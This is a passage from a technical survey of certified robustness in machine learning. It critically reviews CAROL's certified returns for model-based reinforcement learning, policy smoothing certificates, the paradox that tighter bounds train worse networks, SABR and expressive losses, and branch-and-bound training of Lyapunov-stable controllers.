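One-step training has an advantage because the box starts from a single known state and has no time to grow. Over ten steps, the doubling in the cancelling example would make the bound mostly conservatism, and its gradient would mostly push the policy towards ignoring the state. The experiments did not vary the training length, so it's unclear whether two or three steps would have helped.

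Apart from the constraint, training follows model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which learns mainly from transitions generated by the learned model. CAROL alternates between collecting real transitions, fitting the model to them, and updating the policy. The gradient of the robustness loss updates only the policy, so training cannot make the bounds look better by flattening the model, as it can with the critic in SA-SC. The radius rises gradually from almost 0 to its final value, and each training step takes about twice as long as in MBPO.

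### What the theorem guarantees

A bound computed in a learned model holds for the real environment only as far as the model is right. The main theorem states how much has to be subtracted. Let R̂ be the average lower bound from N rollouts of T steps, and let p be the probability that the model's error in one step exceeds the limit m. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true worst-case return ≥ R̂ − √(Var / (δN)) − (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ) · C

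Var is the variance of the lower bound across rollouts, so the second term allows for the chance that the sampled rollouts were unusually favourable. With 25 rollouts and 95% confidence, this term is about 0.9 standard deviations.

The third term accounts for model errors larger than m. If the error stays within m at every step, the boxes contain the real states and the bound is valid. One larger error is enough to put the real state outside its box, and the chance of at least one such error grows quickly with the length of the rollout. With p = 0.01, that chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63 over 100 steps.

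C limits how much return such a failure can hide:

C = L_r (1 + L_π) · d · (xᵀ + (1 − x)T − 1) / (1 − x)², with x = L_E L_π

Here d is the largest error the model can make, and L_r, L_π and L_E are the fastest rates at which the reward, the policy's action and the model's prediction change with their inputs. The number x describes how an error in one state carries over to the next. For T = 100, the fraction is 900 if x = 0.9 and about 1.4 million if x = 1.1.

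The published x is too small. The next state depends on the current state both directly and through the action, but the proof counts only the path through the action. Suppose the environment moves the state by d in every step, the model predicts no movement, and the policy always outputs 0. Then L_π and x are 0, so according to the proof the model is never off by more than d, but after ten steps it is off by 10d. For the reward, the proof includes both paths through the factor 1 + L_π, and the same factor would correct x to L_E(1 + L_π). In simulations with short time steps, the next state is close to the current one, so L_E is usually around 1 or higher and the corrected x exceeds 1. Over long rollouts, C then becomes so large that the theorem is informative only if p is almost 0.

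A second theorem shows that if some policy satisfies the constraint, an exact solution of the Lagrangian training problem also satisfies it and has the lowest ordinary loss among the policies that do. Gradient descent on a neural network is not guaranteed to find this solution.

### Certified returns on four robots

Yang and colleagues trained CAROL on Hopper, Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The training radius was 0.075 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.05 for Ant and Walker2d. For the main certified results, they reduced the radius to 1/255, about 0.004, because the boxes grow too fast at larger radii. They trained with interval bound propagation and certified with CROWN, which is slower but gives tighter bounds.

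The CAROL paper's charts show the certified return per step for different numbers of steps, averaged over 25 starting states. CAROL's bounds were higher than those of MBPO, the same algorithm without the constraint. They still worsened quickly as the number of steps grew, and were no longer good at 10 steps for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah. Episodes of these tasks normally last up to 1000 steps, so for these two robots the certificates are useful for at most 2% of a full-length episode, at a radius 13 to 19 times smaller than in training.

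The charts show R̂ without the theorem's two error terms. The limit m covers 90% of the measured model errors, which corresponds to p = 0.1. At that rate, the chance of at least one larger error is 65% over 10 steps and 88% over 20. The errors were measured in states that random policies visited. A robot mostly stumbles under a random policy but runs under a trained one, so the model may be less accurate in the states a trained policy visits. The rollout as published also has no operation that ends the episode when Hopper or Walker2d falls. If it keeps adding predicted rewards after a possible fall, the bound may be too high.

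To check the bounds, the researchers compared the certified return with the return under the MAD attack from the same starting states. The certified return was always lower, and the gap widened with the number of steps. They take the lower certified return as a sign that the bounds are valid. This is weak evidence, since a bound can be lower than the return under an attack like MAD and still be higher than the true worst case.

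State-adversarial PPO and RADIAL-PPO do not learn a model, so to compare them with CAROL, Yang and colleagues trained five additional models on data from random policies and used these to certify all the policies. CAROL's bounds were slightly lower than with its own model but consistently better than those of the other two methods. When the researchers set m to 0, as if the models were perfect, all bounds rose and the ranking stayed much the same, so CAROL's lead does not come from the allowance for model error. As with the set-based agents, the lead may come from less sensitive policies or from tighter enclosures.

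### The cost in ordinary performance

According to Yang and colleagues, the certification requirements "do not significantly compromise empirical performance". They tested this over full episodes at the training radius. Each cell gives the average nominal return, followed by the average return under MAD:

| Robot (ε) | MBPO | State-adversarial PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3246 / 2874 | 3424 / 3214 | 3547 / 3100 | 3290 / 3201 |
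| Ant (0.05) | 4052 / 406 | 5369 / 5327 | 4694 / 4479 | 5697 / 5362 |
| HalfCheetah (0.075) | 7706 / 2315 | 3194 / 3232 | 3687 / 3410 | 5822 / 3962 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 3816 / 3617 | 4272 / 4444 | 2935 / 3023 | 3784 / 3774 |

MBPO is the right baseline for measuring how the constraint affects nominal return, because CAROL is built on it. CAROL's nominal return is within about 1% of MBPO's on Hopper and Walker2d, 41% higher on Ant, and 24% lower on HalfCheetah. Its HalfCheetah return also varies so much between episodes (a standard deviation of 2402) that the agent is probably unreliable as well as slower. The claim therefore holds on three robots and fails on the fourth. The loss on HalfCheetah is still smaller than the one Liang and colleagues measured there for the state-adversarial regulariser, which cut PPO's return by about half.

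CAROL's first place under attack on HalfCheetah also overstates its robustness. MAD reduces its return by 32%, and the baselines appear weaker than the original versions. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, RADIAL and the state-adversarial agent both kept returns above 4000 on HalfCheetah under MAD at twice the radius used here, compared with CAROL's 3962. On Walker2d, RADIAL's nominal return was 5252 in those tests and 2935 here. Differences in software or training may explain the gaps, but CAROL has little lead left when compared with the earlier results.

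The Walker2d and Hopper results are weak evidence for or against CAROL's robustness under attack, because even unprotected MBPO loses only 5% and 11% of its return there. Learned attackers would have been a harder test. The certified returns cover only a few steps at a much smaller radius, so a CAROL agent's true worst case is unknown at the radius and length of the attacks in the table.

In one ablation, CAROL-SS, the ordinary policy loss uses transitions from the real environment instead of the learned model, while the robustness loss still uses the model. CAROL learned much faster and reached a similar or better nominal return, even though CAROL-SS had 5 million steps on Ant and CAROL had 900,000. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to using the same kind of data for both losses. Some of CAROL's good nominal performance may therefore come from model-based learning, which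 would also explain why it does well against baselines built on PPO.

### Certificates without a learned model

Later work has mostly avoided long chains of boxes. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) returned to bounding single decisions. Its controller decides how much data a computer may send over a network before waiting for acknowledgements. A typical requirement is that the controller must not increase this amount while the queuing delay is long. During training, the program computes an interval that encloses all the decisions the controller could make for a range of delays, measures how far it extends beyond the allowed interval, and includes the result in the reward. A controller trained this way had up to 78% lower delays in the slowest 5% of cases than Orca, the learned controller it was based on, with similar use of bandwidth. Because the requirement concerns only the next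 decision, the certificate needs no model of the network and no box has to be carried into a second step, but the certificate also gives no bound on the return.

Policy smoothing also bounds the return, but without enclosing the network's outputs. The agent adds random noise to every observation before it acts. An adversary can only shift the distribution of noisy observations, and as long as the shifted distribution overlaps strongly with the original, the expected return cannot change much. Researchers can estimate the return without an adversary from many ordinary episodes and calculate how far it could fall, without needing a model of the environment or bounds on the network's layers. *CROP* introduced such certificates for both single actions and total reward, and *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) tightened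 the bounds on total reward. The guarantee covers only the policy with the added noise, which may perform worse than the policy without it.

The two methods also cover different disturbances. CAROL allows an error of up to ε in every coordinate at every step, while smoothing usually limits the combined size of all errors in an episode. Hopper's state has 11 coordinates. Shifting each of them by 0.075 for 1000 steps produces errors with a combined size, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, of 0.075 · √11,000 ≈ 7.9, so a smoothing certificate for a combined size of 1 would not cover them.

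Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use smoothing to study how training affects the certified return. They train agents to be risk-averse, roughly by maximising the average return minus a multiple of its variance. On standard control tasks and a machine replacement problem, moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified return, especially for large disturbances. Stronger risk aversion lowered it again because the policies became too cautious. Li and colleagues call this the first attempt to improve such certificates through training rather than only compute them, although CAROL had done so three years earlier. The size penalty in set-based classifiers had a similar effect, with verified accuracy rising to a peak and then falling, but smoothing uses no enclosure that could become loose.

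## Why tighter bounds do not always train better networks

CAROL trains policies with interval bounds but certifies them with CROWN, whose bounds are tighter. For classifiers, training with tighter bounds has often produced networks with fewer certifiable predictions. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) investigated the cause in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*.

### Better bounds, worse networks

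They first trained a network on MNIST in the ordinary way and calculated how many test images each kind of bound could certify at radii from 0 to 0.07. They then trained the same architecture with each kind of bound and certified each network with the bound used to train it, at ε = 0.3.

| Bounds | Ordinary network, average certified (%) | Network trained with these bounds, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
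| Intervals (IBP) | 10 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 25 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 31 | 75.4 |
| Zonotopes | 43 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 48 | 70.2 |

hBox uses intervals only for neurons whose ReLU could be either on or off, and tracks the others exactly. CROWN-IBP is the combination of intervals and a backward pass that Zhang and colleagues used for the state-adversarial regulariser. The order in the two columns is almost reversed. Across six combinations of network and dataset, intervals came first in five. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and intervals 40.4%.

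hBox is never looser than intervals, so it would certify at least 86.8% of the images for the network trained with intervals. Weights that good therefore exist for hBox, but training with hBox produced weights that reached only 83.7%. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds make it harder for gradient descent to find good weights.

### A jump and a curve

A variant of the two cancelling neurons shows how this happens. Both neurons now compute ReLU(x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable weight. The network outputs their difference, which is always 0. Training tries to raise the lower bound on this output:

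| w | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2 |
| hBox | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.9 | 0 |
| Zonotopes | 0 | −0.375 | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.095 | 0 |

With hBox, the bound jumps from almost −2 to 0 at w = 1, because both neurons are then always on and their values cancel exactly. At w = 0.9, a small increase in w would make the bound exact, but the gradient reflects only the slope below w = 1, which favors decreasing w. Training therefore lowers w to −1, where the bound is also exact but both neurons are off and contribute nothing. A network that starts at w = 1.05 can also end up at −1 if an update made for some other reason moves w below 1.

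CROWN has a different jump. For each uncertain neuron, it uses one of two lower limits, depending on whether the neuron's interval extends further above or below zero. As w rises past 0, CROWN's lower bound on each neuron drops from 0 to −1, although the true minimum stays at 0.

The zonotope bound has no jumps, but it follows the curve −(1 − w²)/2, while the interval bound follows straight lines. The curve is flat at w = 0, where the bound is loosest, so the gradient there gives no direction for descent. In a deeper network, each neuron's slope u/(u − l) is a fraction whose numerator and denominator depend on earlier weights, and later layers combine and multiply these fractions. Jovanović and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the highest power with which a change in the first layer's weights can enter the output bounds. That power is 1 for intervals at any depth, but their formula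 allows up to 60,000 for zonotopes in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Real networks need not come near this limit, but functions with high powers can have many local optima. In one of their tests, the zonotope bound was tighter than the interval bound at every point along the search path, yet gradient descent got stuck at a worse value.

To test the effect of jumps separately, they loosened the intervals before every ReLU. Widening each end by 2 reduced the certified share on MNIST to 73.4%. They then widened the ends by varying amounts of at most 2, which makes the bound tighter but also makes it jump. With one jump per unit, the certified share rose to 78.3%. With 300 it fell to 24.9%, and with 1000 it was 11.3%, about what a network would get by always answering "1". So tighter bounds do help training, as long as they have few jumps. They could not isolate the effect of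 sensitivity as cleanly, because changes that reduced it often made the bounds looser or less continuous.

### How intervals become tight

Interval bounds are loose for ordinary networks, but training a network with them makes them tighter. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) describes earlier work showing that they are close to the best possible bounds for networks trained this way. The training tightens the bounds by restricting the network's weights, which makes the network less accurate.

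In their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 2/255, clean accuracy was 91.27% with ordinary training, 88.67% with training on PGD attacks, and 67.49% with IBP. The PGD-trained network was also more accurate under attack than the IBP network, at 72.41% against 56.10%. Most of the accuracy lost with IBP therefore seems to come from making intervals tight, and only a small part from resisting attacks. However, the verifier could certify almost nothing for the PGD-trained network. That estimate rests on the first ten images, none of which it could certify within 1000 seconds each.

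### A small box around an attacked image

SABR, which Koller and colleagues used as a baseline, reduces this loss in performance by propagating a smaller box. The method, introduced in *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022), first runs a PGD attack and then places a box of radius λε around the attacked image, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the full one. For a pixel with brightness 0.5, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, the full range is 0.4 to 0.6. If the attack changes the brightness to 0.6, SABR propagates the range from 0.52 to 0.6. With λ = 1 the method is ordinary IBP, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes training on attacked images.

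Shrinking the box often shrinks the output range by a larger factor. Suppose the input of a ReLU is centred on −1. With a radius of 3 the output ranges from 0 to 2, with a radius of 1.5 it ranges from 0 to 0.5, and with a radius of 1 or less it is always 0. Müller and colleagues prove that the output box grows more than proportionally with the input box, on average, when negative inputs are more common than positive ones, which they found to be the case in trained networks. Each linear layer then widens the boxes, typically by a factor of 10 to 100.

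Training with SABR means giving up a sound bound during training, because a perturbed image outside the small box may cause a higher loss than the one SABR computes. The final certificates are still valid, because the verifier checks the full box. But training has not made the intervals tight for that box, so the verifier has to split the problem into many cases, which takes much longer than a single pass.

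### Mixing attacks and bounds

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, keep the full box but reduce its influence. An expressive loss has a weight α that can move it from the loss on an attacked image (α = 0) to the loss computed from bounds (α = 1). Their CC-IBP method mixes the leads of the correct class over the other classes:

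(1 − α) · lead on the attacked image + α · lower bound on the lead

The loss is the cross-entropy for this mixed lead. A related method, MTL-IBP, computes a separate loss for each lead and then mixes the losses.

For example, suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2 on the attacked image, but the intervals prove only that its lead is at least −6. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP computes its loss from a lead of 1.2. A small change in the bound then changes the loss by about 0.02 times as much, compared with 0.10 for MTL-IBP and almost 1 for IBP. CC-IBP and MTL-IBP therefore put much less pressure on the network to tighten its intervals than IBP does, and CC-IBP reduces that pressure further when the attacked image is safely classified.

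Like SABR, these methods use an unsound training loss, since the mixture can lie below the true worst-case loss. They also leave more work to the verifier.

### What the methods gain after careful tuning

Earlier comparisons often copied the results of older methods, which had used other verifiers and less tuning. Mao and colleagues retrained all the methods with the same seven-layer architecture, tuned each one, and certified the networks with a verifier that splits into cases. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent:

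| Images (ε) | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.1) | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.94 / 98.21 | 99.08 / 98.40 | 99.18 / 98.37 |
| MNIST (0.3) | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.74 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10 (2/255) | 67.49 / 55.99 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 48.51 / 35.28 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
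| TinyImageNet (1/255) | 26.77 / 19.82 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

Relaxing the pressure for tight intervals during training helps most when the disturbance is small. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, MTL-IBP improves on IBP by 11 points in clean accuracy and 8 in certified accuracy. At 8/255, it still gains almost 6 points in clean accuracy but only 0.1 in certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues found that at small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds, while at large radii the relationship was unclear.

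Tuning also shrank some published leads. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best method's lead over IBP in certified accuracy fell from 0.52 points to 0.15. The paradox also looks weaker here, since CROWN-IBP beats IBP in three of the five settings. This CROWN-IBP may differ from the one in the paradox experiments, because some versions mix tight and interval bounds during training. Jovanović and colleagues say such mixing can often beat intervals alone.

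Intervals remain the standard choice for training, although *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes smoothing the loss to remove the obstacles that tight bounds create. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes intervals as the method of choice for training and tighter bounds as preferable for verification. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods of certified training build on IBP.

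### Whether a size penalty avoids the paradox

In the set-based training of Koller and colleagues, zonotopes beat intervals by about 0.8 points in both clean and verified accuracy on MNIST. In the paradox experiments, zonotopes did 17 points worse than intervals. Penalising the size of the enclosure may therefore avoid a problem that arises when training uses only the worst output.

The size penalty does not smooth out the curve, though. In the example with w, the F-radius of the output is proportional to 1 − w², so it is flat at w = 0, like the zonotope's lower bound. Differences between the experiments could explain the better result. The penalty usually has a small weight, so the enclosure's size has less influence on training, as in an expressive loss. Koller and colleagues' main MNIST experiments also used ε = 0.1 instead of 0.3, and fewer ReLUs are uncertain at a smaller radius. The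 smaller input sets they built from attacks may also have helped, but only slightly.

The advantage of zonotopes may also be due to random variation. For ReLUs, Koller and colleagues' new zonotope enclosure has the same slope and error band as the formula Jovanović and colleagues give for Singh and colleagues' older one. If Koller and colleagues used that formula for the older enclosure, the two versions should have performed alike, but their verified accuracies differed by about twice as much as those of zonotopes and intervals.

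The tuned results also weaken the case for set-based training as a whole. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Koller and colleagues' set-trained network had clearly higher clean accuracy than their own IBP network, but almost 4 points lower than Mao and colleagues' IBP network. Mao and colleagues' larger network and better tuning might explain this gap, but the choice of verifier cannot, because it does not affect clean accuracy. The evidence is therefore too limited to show that a size penalty avoids the paradox. A fair test would train the same network with a size penalty and with a worst-case loss, using intervals and zonotopes for each, at small and large radii.

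### From classifiers to controllers

The experiments above trained classifiers, so their findings may not apply to policies. In reinforcement learning, the training targets and the states the agent visits change as the policy changes, which could make losses that are hard to optimize either more or less of a problem. In the few relevant results for Atari policies, plain intervals worked well for RADIAL but not for the state-adversarial method.

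There is direct evidence from controllers for another way of keeping enclosures small, which is to split the input region during training. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, used it to train controllers that provably bring a system to a goal state. Their proof relies on a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to each state, much like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. V is 0 at the goal and positive everywhere else. For every state s with V(s) below a threshold ρ, the next state s′ must satisfy

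V(s′) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(s)

for a constant κ above 0, and it must stay inside the box of states under study. For example, if a controller halves its distance s from the goal at every step, V(s) = s² falls to a quarter each time, so the condition holds with κ = 0.75.

The states with V(s) < ρ form the certified region. From any of them, the next state stays in the region and has a lower V, so the system converges to the goal. The verifier needs to check only one step for each state, which avoids the growing boxes of CAROL's long rollouts. However, it has to cover every state in the region instead of a small neighbourhood of one observation, and a single enclosure for all of them would be far too loose.

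### Splitting during training

Shi and colleagues train the controller and the Lyapunov function together. They divide the states into a grid of boxes and compute an upper bound on how badly the states in each box could violate the Lyapunov condition. Training lowers these bounds. After every pass through the boxes, the program halves only the boxes it can't yet verify, splitting each along the coordinate that reduces the loss most.

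Another term in the loss rewards a large certified region. Without it, training could satisfy the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing, much as a size penalty alone would favour a policy that ignores its observations.

For a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million during training. At the end, 95.6% of them needed no further splitting. A separate verifier then split the rest until it had proved the condition everywhere.

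The table compares this method with an earlier one that trains on individual states violating the condition, much like training on attacks. The region's size is its volume in the units of the state.

| System | Training | Certified region | Training time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Individual states | 239 | 8.4 min | 33 s |
| | Splitting | 505 | 1.7 min | 1.8 s |
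| 2D quadrotor | Individual states | 3.29 | 8.1 min | 1.1 h |
| | Splitting | 54.39 | 1.5 h | 49 s |
| 2D quadrotor, estimated state | Individual states | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.5 min | 8.9 h |
| | Splitting | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 h | 0.8 h |

On the quadrotors, splitting moves much of the work from verification to training. For the ordinary quadrotor, the total time rises from 1.24 hours with the earlier method to 1.51 hours, but the certified region is 16 times as large. For the quadrotor with an estimated state, the region is 164 times as large. Because that task has eight dimensions, this is equivalent to making the region about 1.9 times as wide in every direction. The region still fills only about 0.1% of the box of states under study.

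Verification is faster partly because it reuses the boxes from training. When the verifier started from scratch, it took 144 seconds for the ordinary quadrotor and did not finish within 12 hours for the quadrotor with an estimated state, possibly because it had to cover a much larger region.

Shi and colleagues trained controllers with CROWN, using intervals for the inner layers, so tight bounds can work well in control. Their controllers had only eight neurons per hidden layer, and small boxes leave fewer ReLUs uncertain, which should reduce the jumps. But Shi and colleagues did not train the same controllers with intervals alone, so their results do not show whether the paradox occurs in control.

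Splitting also takes more computation as the number of state variables grows. Halving every side of a box produces 64 smaller boxes for the six-dimensional quadrotor and 2048 for the 11-dimensional Hopper. Splitting only the difficult boxes delays this growth, but Shi and colleagues tested no system with more than eight dimensions.

Their guarantee concerns convergence to the goal, not the return, and they did not measure how certification affects ordinary performance. The guarantee also covers a different kind of error from the one that attacks on policies introduce. In the task with an estimated state, four of the eight dimensions measure the estimate's error, which the controller has to bring to zero along with the state. An adversary that disturbs every observation by up to ε would keep introducing new errors. The controller that halves its distance from the goal could then be held at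 a distance of ε, where V would stop falling, so the condition could hold only outside a small area around the goal.
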